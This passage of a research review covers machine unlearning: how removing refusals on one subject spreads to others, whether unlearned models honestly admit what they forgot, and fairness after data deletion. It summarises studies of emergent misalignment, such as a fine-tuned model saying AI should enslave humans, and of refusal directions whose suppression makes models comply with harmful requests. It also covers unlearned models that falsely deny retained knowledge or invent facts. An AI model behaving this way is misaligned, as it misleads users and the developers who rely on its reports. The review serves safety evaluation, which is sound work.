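This is weak evidence that overlap causes the spread. With only two interventions, any property that distinguishes safety from cybersecurity will seem to explain the difference. For instance, the safety requests came from several benchmarks and the cybersecurity requests from one, so the safety forget set may have been more varied. Some results also fit the overlap explanation poorly. Mistral's toxicity score hardly changed after the safety unlearning, despite the overlap. In Qwen, removing cybersecurity refusals reduced refusals on sensitive content more than on safety. A better test would use the overlap to predict where the losses would appear, then remove refusals on each of the seven subjects in turn.

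Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, ran a larger test of this kind on a different intervention, fine-tuning models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sporting advice. Before training, they measured the distance between a model's internal activity on each of 822 other prompts and its average activity on the training prompts. After training, the models gave more harmful answers to the closer prompts. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the original models.

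Zhang and colleagues found a related pattern in the activity itself, which shifted during fine-tuning in more similar ways on test prompts that overlapped more with the training prompts. In a middle layer, a curve based on the overlap explained about 84% of the variation in the similarity of the shifts, compared with 3% for random directions. In the last layer, it explained only 26%. Both studies are correlational, and neither removed refusals by unlearning, but they make it more plausible that internal closeness helps predict which subjects will be adversely affected.

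Refusals on different subjects may also share a mechanism specific to refusal. Andy Arditi and others reported in 2024 that a single direction in a model's activity largely controls refusal. Weakening the activity along this direction makes the model comply with harmful requests, and strengthening it makes the model refuse harmless ones. If refusal depended only on this direction, removing refusals on one subject without affecting the rest would be hard.

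*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, from refusing hate speech and crime to refusing questions too vague to answer, in three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Each kind had its own direction. In Gemma-2-9B, the similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. Yet strengthening almost any of them made the models refuse nearly everything, including harmless prompts. The directions differed in how they made the models refuse, with one producing moral objections, for example, and another short expressions of confusion.

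They then broke the activity down into smaller features. A small core of features was active in many kinds of refusal, and a larger number were active in only one or a few. Removing a direction built from all 11 kinds eliminated 70% to 87% of the refusals, far more than removing most of the directions built from a single kind.

A shared core would explain why trying to remove safety refusals also removes refusals about hacking, but not why cybersecurity unlearning had so little effect on refusals about other subjects. Perhaps refusals of attack requests rely more on their own features, so training can suppress them without changing the core. Nobody has checked this in the models that Mushtaq and colleagues used, and Joad and colleagues make no claim about much larger models.

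### Whether this is emergent misalignment

Mushtaq and colleagues call the spread "emergent misalignment", a term that Jan Betley and others introduced in 2025. Betley's group fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security holes, and the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, in one case saying that AI should enslave humans. The fine-tuned model gave such answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions, while the original model gave none, according to Nature Asia's Japanese-language summary of the work, *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある* (2026).

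Giving harmful answers to innocent questions is different from failing to refuse harmful requests. If a user says they are bored, a model like Betley's might suggest something dangerous. A model that has merely lost its refusals would suggest a film, but it would also help plan a burglary if asked. Mushtaq and colleagues mostly measured refusals. They included harmless prompts from XSTest but report only how often the models refused them, so their results can't be used to distinguish these two kinds of model.

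The bias scores have a simpler explanation than harmful values. When a question asks which of two people is guilty, a model that no longer answers "nobody can tell" will probably name one of them. A prejudiced model would name members of one religion more often than the other, but Mushtaq and colleagues don't report who the models named. Qwen's toxicity score is stronger evidence of harmful values, because 29% of its answers counted as toxic after the safety unlearning, though the prompts came from ToxiGen, which is designed around abusive statements.

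*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei et al., 2026) provides the most direct evidence that a model's ability to refuse harmful requests can be separated from its ability to produce harmful answers. Orgad and colleagues identified weights that contributed to harmful answers but mattered little for ordinary tasks, and set them to zero, changing at most one weight in 100,000. The models then produced far less harmful content, even under jailbreaks, but could still recognise harmful requests, refuse them and explain their dangers. When the researchers instead removed the weights behind refusal, the models could still produce harmful answers as before.

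A model can therefore refuse less without any change in the mechanisms that produce harmful content. *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (2026) is consistent with this, describing a small set of neurons in the last layer that acts as a gate between a refusal and a harmful answer. On this view, unlearning refusals opens the gate but leaves the mechanisms that produce harmful content mostly unchanged.

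The argument is weaker for Mistral. Orgad and colleagues found no separate set of harmful-answer weights in Mistral-7B-Instruct once the model no longer refused, which they attribute to its lack of explicit alignment training. As a side effect, their method also made the altered models refuse harmless questions about money more often.

Emergent misalignment seems to depend on another set of weights. Orgad and colleagues removed weights associated with it before fine-tuning models on bad medical, sporting or financial advice. The models still learned the bad advice but gave fewer harmful answers on other subjects. Removing the harmful-answer weights did not have this effect. In most cases, removing weights identified with one kind of bad advice also reduced the spread of harmful answers after fine-tuning on another kind.

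Li and colleagues argue against the idea that any harmful training switches on the same general capacity for bad behaviour. In a model trained on bad medical advice, they suppressed the direction associated with misalignment in a model trained on insecure code, and the rate of misaligned answers rose from 4.5% to 15.3%. Suppressing the medical model's own direction cut the rate to 1.3%. Li and colleagues also found that the directions for medical and financial advice were very similar, and that in most layers neither had much similarity to the direction for insecure code. The results of Orgad and colleagues might suggest a general capacity, but the two findings may be compatible, because the datasets that Orgad and colleagues used all consist of people asking for advice.

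They also reject the idea that the fine-tuned models have adopted an "evil persona". Harmful answers were strongly linked to distance from the training data in the fine-tuned models, but showed no consistent link in ordinary models they prompted to behave maliciously.

Zhang and colleagues discuss the more ordinary possibility that new training can overwrite earlier safety training. This is the simplest explanation for what Mushtaq and colleagues observed, because NPO trained the models directly against their own refusals. "Spill-over of lost refusals" describes the result more accurately than "emergent misalignment", unless someone shows that these models also give harmful answers to innocent questions.

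Whether developers call the problem lost refusals or emergent misalignment affects what they test. Detecting lost refusals requires harmful requests on many subjects besides the target, while detecting emergent misalignment requires ordinary questions and someone to check the answers for harmful content. A hospital should run both tests before its chatbot talks to patients, because training on a retain set full of refusals doesn't teach the model how to answer ordinary messages, such as one from a patient who is bored.

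## Checking honesty about what was forgotten

Suppose a patient finds an old packet of Vioxx, the withdrawn painkiller, and asks a chatbot whether it is safe to take. If a developer has removed the chatbot's knowledge of the drug, an honest chatbot would say it doesn't know, and would stick to that answer if the patient asked whether it was sure.

When Gu and colleagues asked about Vioxx, the RMU model produced a made-up description and the NPO model produced repeated tokens. The made-up description is more dangerous because it reads like an ordinary answer, whereas the repeated tokens are useless but let the patient see that something has gone wrong.

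Unlearning doesn't by itself require honesty, since the reference model, retrained without the removed data, might also invent a description. Gu and colleagues add honesty as a requirement and define it by behaviour. On a forgotten subject, a model is dishonest if it confidently reproduces the removed knowledge or makes up a substitute. It is also dishonest if it claims not to know, then drops the claim when someone rephrases the question or gently presses for an answer. On other subjects, it should stay as accurate and honest as before.

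### Asking twice

Gu and colleagues tested nine methods on the biology questions in WMDP. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. The tester takes the option to which the model gives the highest probability as its answer. This always produces an answer, so the score reflects the model's knowledge even if it has learned to refuse.

They also put about 1,200 of the questions to the models without the options. The rejection rate is the share of questions that the model declines or says it can't answer. They then ask a follow-up after each refusal and calculate

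$$\text{stability} = \frac{\text{questions refused both times}}{\text{questions refused the first time}}, \qquad \text{two-round rate} = \text{rejection rate} \times \text{stability}.$$

Suppose a tester asks a model 200 questions and it refuses 120, a rejection rate of 60%. When the tester asks again about those 120, the model refuses 60, so its stability is 50%. The two-round rate is 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%, or 60 of the 200 questions, which is half the rate the tester would have reported after one round.

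The follow-up is "Are you really sure you don't know the answer to this question?", and the model has to reply yes or no. "Yes" counts as standing by the refusal, so a model that tends to say yes to everything will score as consistent.

The program that recognises refusals looks for wording such as "I don't know" or "sorry". When Gu and colleagues checked it against another language model's judgement of 4,000 answers, it had flagged 2.3% of the non-refusals as refusals. Rejection rates of one or two per cent may therefore include hardly any real refusals.

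### Invention, broken output and hidden knowledge

These are the results for Zephyr-7B. BLUR is a variant of RMU, ME+GD trains the model to be as uncertain as possible about the next token, and ReVa is the remedy Gu and colleagues propose.

| Model | Refused the first time | Stability | Refused both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.85% | 83% | 1.53% |
| RMU | 1.36% | 14% | 0.19% |
| BLUR | 8.76% | 76% | 6.64% |
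| ME+GD | 3.58% | 87% | 3.10% |
| RMU, then refusal training | 63.41% | 41% | 26.17% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.86% | 75% | 45.42% |
| BLUR, then ReVa | 64.31% | 98% | 63.00% |

The original model could answer many of the questions correctly, so there was little reason for it to refuse. RMU removed most of the knowledge behind those answers, but the model still answered almost every question. It answered 1,597 general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 1,591 before unlearning, so a developer who tested only forgetting and general ability would find nothing wrong.

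Gradient ascent and NPO damage the output more widely. After NPO, Zephyr answered only 53 of the general-knowledge questions correctly. The usual measures of forgetting can count this damage as successful forgetting. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes a model that repeated the word "always" after gradient ascent and got near-zero scores for remembering.

Nonsense can also replace knowledge that nobody meant to remove. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) used keywords from harmful texts to write harmless questions, such as ones about mixing ingredients in cooking. The original models could answer these questions, but a judge gave the unlearned models' answers the lowest score on 75.2% of them, usually because the answers were incomplete or gibberish. On less closely related subjects, the figure was 98.7%. These rates don't reflect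 everyday use, because Ko and colleagues trained another model to search for questions that would produce bad answers. Still, a test of honesty should include harmless questions near the forgotten subject, where an unlearned model may have lost knowledge without acknowledging it.

Refusal training fails in a different way. Gu and colleagues applied it to a second model, which they call Llama-3-8B in one place and Qwen3-8B in another. The rejection rate rose from 5.92% to 15.01%, but accuracy on the multiple-choice questions fell only from 71.09% to 70.70%, so the model kept nearly all the knowledge it was trained to withhold. Its refusals were also fragile, with a stability of 35%, and its two-round rate was 5.3%, slightly below the original model's 5.6%.

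Gu and colleagues call such refusals deceptive, which is too strong for part of their experiment. The replies they used for training included "I cannot provide information about biological weapons or bioterrorism," which a model can say truthfully while knowing the answer. If the tester then asks whether it is sure it doesn't know, the honest reply is "no", and the stability measure counts that as abandoning the refusal. The multiple-choice score still shows that the knowledge remained, but the low stability is weaker evidence of dishonesty than it appears.

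### An irrelevant sentence as a control

Gu and colleagues added "I don't know" as a fifth option on a multiple-choice test, then replaced its text with an irrelevant sentence, such as "I like the weather in California." The NPO version of the second model chose "I don't know" for 71.01% of questions and the irrelevant sentence for 71.12%. It had apparently learned to avoid the first four options regardless of the fifth option's text, rather than to admit ignorance. The original model chose "I don't know" 12.14% of the time and the irrelevant sentence only 2.36%.

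They also repeated the test on Zephyr with the extra option in a random position. The NPO model chose both options less often, picking "I don't know" 19.24% of the time and the irrelevant sentence 17.65% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing among five options. The refusal-trained model did little better, at 22.36% and 19.61%. The original model had the widest gap, at 9.87% and 3.69%, so all the unlearned models tested this way had become worse at distinguishing "I don't know" from an irrelevant sentence.

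### Replacing the facts with false ones

Some developers teach a model a false substitute for the fact it should forget, such as that Stephen King was born in Beijing. This method avoids both gibberish and refusals, but Gu and colleagues count it as dishonest because a plausible falsehood misleads a user more than an admission of ignorance does. Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025) object in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* that the method adds knowledge instead of removing any, and that probing can often still find the original fact.

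A model that invents facts about what it was made to forget may also start inventing them about other subjects. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning*, made two models forget real public figures and then tested them on HaluEval, a benchmark for hallucination (false or unsupported statements). The table shows the models' accuracy on knowledge they should have kept and the share of HaluEval on which they did not hallucinate. The last three methods in the table train on false facts.

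| Method | Llama-3-8B: kept knowledge | Llama-3-8B: no hallucination | Mistral-7B: kept knowledge | Mistral-7B: no hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 70.8% | 82.5% | 81.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 79.3% | 65.7% | 58.4% | 77.2% |
| NPO | 73.1% | 66.2% | 65.0% | 79.5% |
| Refusal training | 74.1% | 85.1% | 57.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO, refusals preferred | 68.9% | 91.8% | 68.4% | 71.5% |
| DPO, false facts preferred | 41.0% | 44.9% | 37.1% | 33.5% |
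| Training on false passages | 53.2% | 38.2% | 59.0% | 70.6% |
| AltPO | 52.8% | 45.4% | 45.5% | 56.6% |

In both models, the three methods that use false facts did worst on HaluEval. Ye and colleagues conclude that training on falsehoods leaves a lasting tendency to fabricate. General damage could explain part of this, because all three destroyed more unrelated knowledge than the other methods in Llama, as did two of them in Mistral. In Mistral, gradient ascent and training on false passages preserved almost equal amounts of unrelated knowledge, and their HaluEval scores were only 6.6 points apart. But training on false passages removed far less of the target knowledge, so it did more harm for each fact forgotten.

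The Llama models' high refusal scores also call for caution. Ye and colleagues suspect that these models benefited from refusing too much, because HaluEval's scoring can favour a refusal.

One cause of the damage is that the false facts often contradict one another. If one passage places King's birth in Beijing and another in Tokyo, training on them pushes the weights in conflicting directions. Ye and colleagues found that gradients conflicted in nearly half of the pairs of false passages, compared with fewer than 10% of the pairs of true ones. When they wrote a consistent false biography and generated every passage from it, forgetting improved. Accuracy on the forgotten people fell from 48.8% to 37.6%, while kept knowledge stayed about the same. General truthfulness barely changed, with the TruthfulQA score rising from 51.0% to 51.3%.

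### Teaching a model to admit what it has lost

ReVa, short for refusal-vector alignment, starts from a model that has already been through RMU. Gu and colleagues ask this model 20 questions that nobody could expect it to answer, such as how many neurons a particular John Smith has in his brain, and instruct it to admit uncertainty. They record its internal activity just before it replies and average the recordings into a direction $r$, which represents being about to say "I don't know". They then train the model with RMU's objective again, with $r$ in place of the random direction:

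$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_F}\big\|h_\theta(x) - c\,r\big\|^2.$$

This moves the model's activations on hazardous text towards those it has when it admits ignorance, while a retain loss on Wikipedia articles protects its handling of ordinary text.

The two-round rate rose from 0.19% after RMU alone to 45.42%, compared with 26.17% for refusal training after RMU. Accuracy on the multiple-choice questions was 30.56%, so the model was mostly disclaiming knowledge it had lost. It answered 1,592 general-knowledge questions correctly, which rules out that it claims ignorance broadly, but this doesn't show how it handles harmless biology close to the forget set. Training took about six minutes.

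ReVa depends on the earlier unlearning step. When Gu and colleagues skipped RMU, accuracy stayed at 64.73% and the model refused only 2.43% of the questions. They call this superficial refusal, although the model rarely refused.

Even when RMU was applied first, the model answered about 39% of the questions at the first attempt. Over five rounds of natural follow-up questions, its rejection rate fell from 63.98% to 25.49%. It rarely chose "I don't know" in multiple-choice tests (7.18% in one of the paper's tables and 3.18% in another). Gu and colleagues tested ReVa only on WMDP and didn't check whether further training would undo it.

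Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, aim for the same combination, which they call "honest ignorance", in models that read images. They trained models on invented people, then made the models forget 5% of those people. Their method, FASD, applies NPO's loss only to the words that carry the answer, such as a person's name. At the same time, it trains the model to imitate a copy of itself that has been told the information is unavailable. FASD first removes the forgotten words from the copy's predictions so that the model can't relearn them.

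To separate the effects, the researchers switched off one part at a time in Qwen3-VL-8B. In forced choice, the model must pick one of four answers and can't decline. The quality of its refusals is scored out of 5.

| Version | Forced-choice accuracy | Quality of refusals | Retained questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 15.83% | 4.42 | 1.16% |
| Without suppression of answers | 50.00% | 4.10 | 0.53% |
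| Without refusal training | 58.33% | 1.09 | 0% |
| Without retain loss | 8.33% | 5.00 | 100% |

The second row is the clearest example of hidden knowledge, because that model declined to answer almost as gracefully as the full version but could still pick the right answer half the time. Chen and colleagues treat suppression as removing knowledge and refusal training as shaping behaviour. The third row doesn't fit this division. Suppression alone left accuracy at 58.33%, so the forgetting came from the two parts together.

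An accuracy of 15.83% is below the 25% expected from guessing. If the model had learned to rank the right answer last, someone could recover it by reversing the ranking. Chen and colleagues found that the right answer was spread over all four ranks. Discarding the model's first choice and guessing among the other three would succeed only 28.07% of the time.

The model seemed to forget less on a separate test set about the same people, which wasn't used in training. Its accuracy on ordinary multiple-choice questions in that set fell only from 60.83% to 40%, so its claims of ignorance would often have been untrue. The accuracy of the smaller Qwen3-VL-4B fell to 7.5%.

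*Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) also combines erasure with refusal. It calculates an "energy" score meant to measure whether the model has knowledge relevant to a question, and uses the score to trigger refusals when the model is in use.

Teaching a model to admit ignorance may require less new learning than it seems. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* that fine-tuned models could still recognise the limits of their knowledge but had become worse at expressing them. Restoring a small set of neurons to their earlier state recovered about a third of the lost honesty. The study covered ordinary fine-tuning, so whether the same holds after unlearning is an open question.

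### Confidence as a form of honesty

A model can also mislead by being too sure of a wrong answer. Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. To measure it, testers sort the answers into groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. If group $B_m$ holds $|B_m|$ of the $N$ answers, the expected calibration error is

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\big|.$$

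If a model is 80% confident on each of 100 questions and gets 60 of them right, its calibration error is 0.2. An honest model that has forgotten the answer to a question with four options should be about 25% confident in each option.

Shukla and Modi (2026), in *Calibration vs Decision Making*, measured calibration in Llama-3.1-8B on TOFU's invented authors. The calibration error was about 0.04 after the model learned about these authors, and it stayed similarly low after unlearning, even though accuracy on the forgotten authors fell. That is encouraging, but the forgotten authors made up at most 10% of the data, so an average over all questions could hide serious overconfidence about them. A developer should therefore calculate the error for the forgotten authors separately.

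Shukla and Modi also found that the unlearned models relied more on shortcuts. They counted an answer as using a shortcut if at least one of the words that most influenced it was strongly associated with a particular answer option across the whole dataset. Such words have little to do with the author being asked about. A model whose confidence matches its accuracy on a benchmark can therefore still be unreliable on questions that lack these words.

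### Whether invention or denial is dishonest

In ordinary use, a lie is a statement the speaker believes to be false. By that standard, the RMU model's description of Vioxx probably isn't a lie, because the model seems to have lost the facts it would have to contradict. None of these experiments measured intent, however. Gu and colleagues' definition considers only behaviour, which is appropriate for patients because a false description would mislead them whether or not it was a lie.

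The distinction still matters to the developer because the two faults need different repairs. A model that makes up answers has to learn to admit ignorance, while one that denies knowledge it still has must either lose that knowledge or stop denying it.

Denying knowledge comes closer to lying. If a model replies "I don't know" and then picks the right answer from a list, its reply was false, because its weights still held the answer. The model may only be repeating words that training made probable, but the developer chose those words, and a developer who has seen the multiple-choice scores knows they are untrue.

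Denial is usually worse than an open refusal because it can convince a person who asked for deletion that the data is gone, when someone else may still be able to extract it. *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Knowledge?* (2025) found refusal-based methods less robust to such extraction than methods based on preference training. But a tester who sees an open refusal at least knows that some of the data may remain.

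The best argument for denial is privacy. If a chatbot replies that it isn't allowed to discuss a woman's criminal record, the reply suggests that she has one. But a developer can avoid this without a false statement by training the model to say, whenever it is asked about a private individual, that it can't provide information about such people.

The choice is harder for models that write out their reasoning before answering. *R-TOFU* (2025) compared ways of training such models to say "I don't know". A version that reasoned its way to uncertainty balanced forgetting and usefulness better than one with a flat refusal, with average scores of 0.60 and 0.48. If the knowledge is gone, the reasoning may help the user understand why there is no answer. If the knowledge is still there, the developer has trained the model to write a false account of its own thinking, which could mislead anyone who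 reads that reasoning to check the model's behaviour. A developer should therefore run a forced-choice test before training a model to claim ignorance, and use an open refusal if the test shows that the knowledge remains.

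## Checking fairness after people's data are deleted

When people ask an organisation to erase their records, their requests determine the forget set, so the developer can't choose a balanced sample. If most requests come from one group, the model may then treat that group's remaining members worse.

### The duty to erase

Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a conditional right to have their personal data erased. It applies, for instance, when someone withdraws consent and the organisation has no other legal ground for using the data. There are exceptions. For example, a lender can refuse to erase repayment records that it must keep by law, though that duty may not cover using them to train a model.

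Article 17 of the GDPR doesn't mention trained models. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, says that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, so regulators have to judge each case by how likely someone is to be able to extract the data. A regulator may order a developer that trained a model unlawfully to erase the data or even the model. The opinion mentions unlearning as a possible response when a model reproduces someone's data, but it sets no general rule on when an erasure request obliges a developer to change a model.

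A lender also has to obey discrimination law. *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* warns that a developer who unlearns data without checking fairness could break that law.

### How a small loss overall can hide a large gap

Let $y = 1$ mean that an applicant would repay a loan, and $\hat{y} = 1$ that the model approves it. Two common measures of group fairness are the statistical parity difference and the equal opportunity difference:

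$$\text{SPD} = \Pr[\hat{y}=1 \mid B] - \Pr[\hat{y}=1 \mid A],$$

$$\text{EOD} = \Pr[\hat{y}=1 \mid B,\, y=1] - \Pr[\hat{y}=1 \mid A,\, y=1].$$

The statistical parity difference compares groups' approval rates among all applicants, while the equal opportunity difference compares them only among applicants who would repay. Each is zero when the rates it compares are equal.

Suppose a lender tests its model on 1,000 applicants who would repay, 900 from group A and 100 from group B. Many members of B have their training data erased, and the lender tests the updated model on the same applicants (the numbers are invented):

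| | Before deletion | After deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Group A approved | 720 of 900 (80%) | 720 of 900 (80%) |
| Group B approved | 76 of 100 (76%) | 66 of 100 (66%) |
| All approved | 796 of 1,000 (79.6%) | 786 of 1,000 (78.6%) |
| Equal opportunity difference | −4 points | −14 points |

Group B makes up a tenth of these applicants, so a ten-point fall in its rate lowers the overall rate by only one point. A lender that looked only at the overall rate would probably accept that drop.

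The statistical parity difference can also fail to reflect the change. Suppose the test also includes applicants who would default, 300 from A and 100 from B. The model approves 20% of them in each group before the deletion, and 30% of those in B afterwards. Its approval rate for all applicants in B is 48% both times, because it approves ten more who would default and ten fewer who would repay. The rate for A stays at 65%, so the statistical parity difference stays at −17 points while the equal opportunity gap more than triples.

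Small groups also make the gap hard to measure. With 100 applicants, an approval rate of 76% has a 95% margin of error of about eight percentage points. But both models scored the same people. If ten of them lose their approval and none gain it, the change is unlikely to be chance, because a split that one-sided would occur only about 1 time in 500 if losses and gains were equally likely.

### SISA and AmnesiacML

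*To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* tested two ways of deleting records. SISA, an exact method, organises training so that the developer has to repeat only a small part of it:

1. The developer divides the records into shards, with each record in only one shard, and divides each shard into slices. With 1,000 records, five shards and five slices per shard, a slice has 40 records.
2. A separate model trains on each shard. Training starts with one slice and adds the others one at a time, and the developer saves the weights at each stage.
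3. When a new applicant arrives, the five models vote.
4. To delete a record from the fourth slice of a shard, the developer goes back to the weights saved before that slice and repeats the rest of that shard's training without the record. The other four models don't change.

The result is what SISA would have produced without the record, apart from randomness in training. It may still differ from a single model trained on all the remaining data.

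Splitting the data can by itself hurt small groups. If 50 of the 1,000 records come from group B, each shard has about ten of them when there are five shards, but only two or three when there are 20. Oesterling and colleagues cite a study by Koch and Soll in which SISA disadvantaged minority classes, meaning outcomes that are rare in the data.

AmnesiacML is an approximate method. Neural networks usually train on small batches of records, and AmnesiacML saves the total change $\gamma_b$ that each batch $b$ made to the weights. To delete some records, the developer finds the set $\mathcal{B}$ of batches that contained them and subtracts their changes:

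$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \sum_{b \in \mathcal{B}} \gamma_b.$$

This also subtracts what the model learned from everyone else's records in those batches. It still leaves an indirect trace of the deleted records, because later batches adjusted weights that those records had already influenced.

### Random and one-sided deletions

*To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* used three standard datasets on income (Adult), bank marketing (Bank) and reoffending (COMPAS), and defined groups by sex, race or age. Before any deletion, SISA with 5 to 20 shards had no consistent effect on fairness, though accuracy fell by up to 10% on the two larger datasets.

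The experiment then deleted between 1% and 20% of the records at random. No method was clearly fairer than the others across the datasets. AmnesiacML seemed the most likely to lose fairness and SISA the least. This is roughly as expected, since random deletion leaves each group's share of the data about the same.

When the experiment removed half of one group's records, plain retraining had only a weak effect on fairness, and AmnesiacML's results were similar. The best results came from a version of SISA that puts the people most likely to request deletion in the same shards, so that fewer models need retraining. It scored best in nine of ten comparisons on disparate impact, the approval rate of the unprivileged group divided by that of the privileged group.

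That result is only partly reassuring. In the lending example, the ratio is 48/65, or 0.74, both before and after the deletion, although qualified members of B fare much worse afterward. The sorted version of SISA may also look stable because most of its voting models don't change. If nearly everyone in B is in one of five shards, deleting half of them affects one model's vote, and the other four models were trained on little data from B. The lender would also have to predict which group will leave and sort its customers accordingly, which is legally risky if the groups are defined by race or sex.

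### Who asks for deletion

Unlearning methods are usually tested by deleting data at random, but real requests won't be random. *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* mentions evidence that wealthy and highly educated people are more likely to request deletion. Cianfarani and Cohen (2026), in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, describe two other patterns. People may act together, for example if a guild of romance novelists votes to withdraw all its members' books. People may also react to earlier deletions. In one example, Alice decides against deletion at first, then changes her mind after other people's deletions alter the model and it starts to reveal her data.

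Oesterling and colleagues describe how such reactions could make a fairness problem worse. When members of a group delete their data, the model performs worse for that group, which gives the remaining members a reason to leave too.

Cianfarani and Cohen also study the worst case, in which someone picks the deletions that damage the model most. They rank records by Shapley value, a measure of how much each one contributes to performance. In image classification, deleting records chosen this way clearly did more damage than deleting random ones. Few real requesters would know how to do this, and Cianfarani and Cohen measured the damage to overall accuracy. Still, their results are a good reason for developers to test deletions concentrated in one group before any requests arrive, for example by removing 10%, 30% and 50% of each group in turn.

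### Why exact unlearning can't close the gap

Suppose many people in group B have irregular incomes but repay their loans, while people in group A with irregular incomes default more often. The deleted records were most of the lender's evidence about B. Without them, the model judges irregular incomes mainly by what happened in A and rejects people in B who would have repaid. This gap between the groups comes from the remaining data, so exact unlearning reproduces it.

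The lender can find out whether the data or the unlearning method caused the gap by training the retrained reference, which takes little compute for a model this small. If the reference also has a 14-point gap, unlearning has worked correctly and the lender needs a fairness correction. If the reference has only a five-point gap, the unlearning method caused most of the problem, and a better method should help.

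### Adding fairness to the objective

Oesterling and colleagues use a classifier that gives each applicant a score $\langle x_i, \theta \rangle$, a weighted sum of the applicant's features $x_i$. To the ordinary prediction loss they add $\gamma$ times a penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{fair}} = \left( \frac{1}{n_A n_B} \sum_{i \in A} \sum_{j \in B} \mathbb{1}[y_i = y_j]\,\big(\langle x_i,\theta\rangle - \langle x_j,\theta\rangle\big) \right)^2.$$

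The penalty pairs every member of A with every member of B who had the same true outcome, averages the differences between their scores, and squares the result. A larger $\gamma$ gives the penalty more weight.

The penalty makes deletion harder. Under an ordinary loss, each record contributes its own term, and an unlearning method can work out the effect of removing that term. The penalty pairs a customer in B with everyone in A who had the same outcome, so deleting that customer removes hundreds of comparisons, which most earlier methods can't handle.

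Oesterling and colleagues calculate the combined effect and correct the weights once, using a Newton step. This step uses the curvature of the loss to estimate where its new minimum lies. They also add random noise to the training objective, so that the small remaining error doesn't reveal whether the model was retrained or unlearned. Their guarantee is weaker when the deleted person belongs to a small group.

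They tested the method with logistic regression on COMPAS, Adult and a survey of high school students (HSLS), grouping people by race. Its results closely matched those of retraining with the penalty under random, minority and majority deletions, and were generally fairer than those of ordinary methods. The table gives accuracy after the largest deletions, with deletion sizes shown as shares of the whole training set.

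| Deletion | COMPAS: ordinary retraining | COMPAS: fair unlearning | Adult: ordinary retraining | Adult: fair unlearning | HSLS: ordinary retraining | HSLS: fair unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% at random | 65.4% | 64.2% | 81.7% | 81.9% | 72.4% | 71.3% |
| 10%, all from the minority | 65.2% | 66.1% | 82.2% | 81.6% | 73.0% | 72.1% |
| 20%, all from the majority | 65.2% | 65.3% | 81.4% | 81.4% | 73.6% | 72.5% |

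Enforcing fairness reduced accuracy by at most 1.2 points in these tests, and sometimes not at all. Updating the model was also faster than retraining it, taking 8.8 seconds rather than 36.8 after a random deletion of 5% of the Adult dataset.

The Adult dataset also shows how overall accuracy can hide the loss of a group. The minority makes up about 10% of the dataset, so the largest minority deletion removed nearly all of the group's records. Even so, the accuracy of ordinary retraining barely changed, from 82.1% to 82.2%. The fair methods became erratic because too few minority records remained for the fairness penalty to compare. When this happens, the lender has to recruit new members of the group who consent to the use of their records.

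The fairness result also depends on the measure used. The penalty targets equalised odds, but Oesterling and colleagues report that the difference in accuracy between groups varied more, and was sometimes larger, with the fair methods.

*Machine Unlearning for Federated Socially Fair k-Means Clustering* (2026) shows that a fairness objective is compatible with exact unlearning. Its method groups similar patients from several hospitals without pooling their records. The objective uses each group's average clustering error, so every record in a group of size $n_g$ has weight $1/n_g$. If one patient leaves a group of 100, the weight of each remaining record rises from 1/100 to 1/99 in every hospital. The hospitals leave group sizes out of the summaries they send to a central server, and the server applies the weights itself. After a deletion, it therefore needs new summaries only from the part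 of the data that changed.

### When people's data are linked

Some models base each prediction about a person partly on the people linked to them, such as friends on a social network, so deleting someone affects predictions about everyone connected to them. *Enabling Group Fairness in Graph Unlearning via Bi-level Debiasing* tested this on datasets including two about credit, German and Credit, and a social network, Pokec-n. Its method, FGU, combines SISA-style shards with a fairness penalty on each shard and another on the combined model, because shards that are fair separately can still give unfair results together. The table gives the size of the statistical parity difference in points, and accuracy where marked.

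| Model | German | Credit | Pokec-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, before deletion | 36.7 | 11.5 | 7.8 |
| Plain retraining, 5% of people deleted | 19.8 | 16.8 | 12.3 |
| Plain retraining, 20% deleted | 40.5 | 21.3 | 31.5 |
| Retraining with fairness, 20% deleted | 6.8 | 4.6 | 6.2 |
| FGU, 20% deleted | 3.9 | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| Accuracy: plain retraining, 20% deleted | 65.7% | 66.5% | 63.6% |
| Accuracy: retraining with fairness, 20% deleted | 64.5% | 65.2% | 60.2% |
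| Accuracy: FGU, 20% deleted | 63.3% | 65.6% | 59.1% |

On Pokec-n, the gap quadrupled even though the model was retrained from scratch, which supports the argument that the remaining data cause it. The evidence from the credit datasets is weaker. Results varied so much between the ten runs (standard deviation of 22.5 points on Credit and 26.7 on German) that chance could explain the increases. On German, the average gap was smaller after a 5% deletion than before it.

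The fairness correction lowered accuracy more here than in Oesterling and colleagues' experiments. On Pokec-n, accuracy fell by 3.4 points with retraining and 4.5 with FGU.

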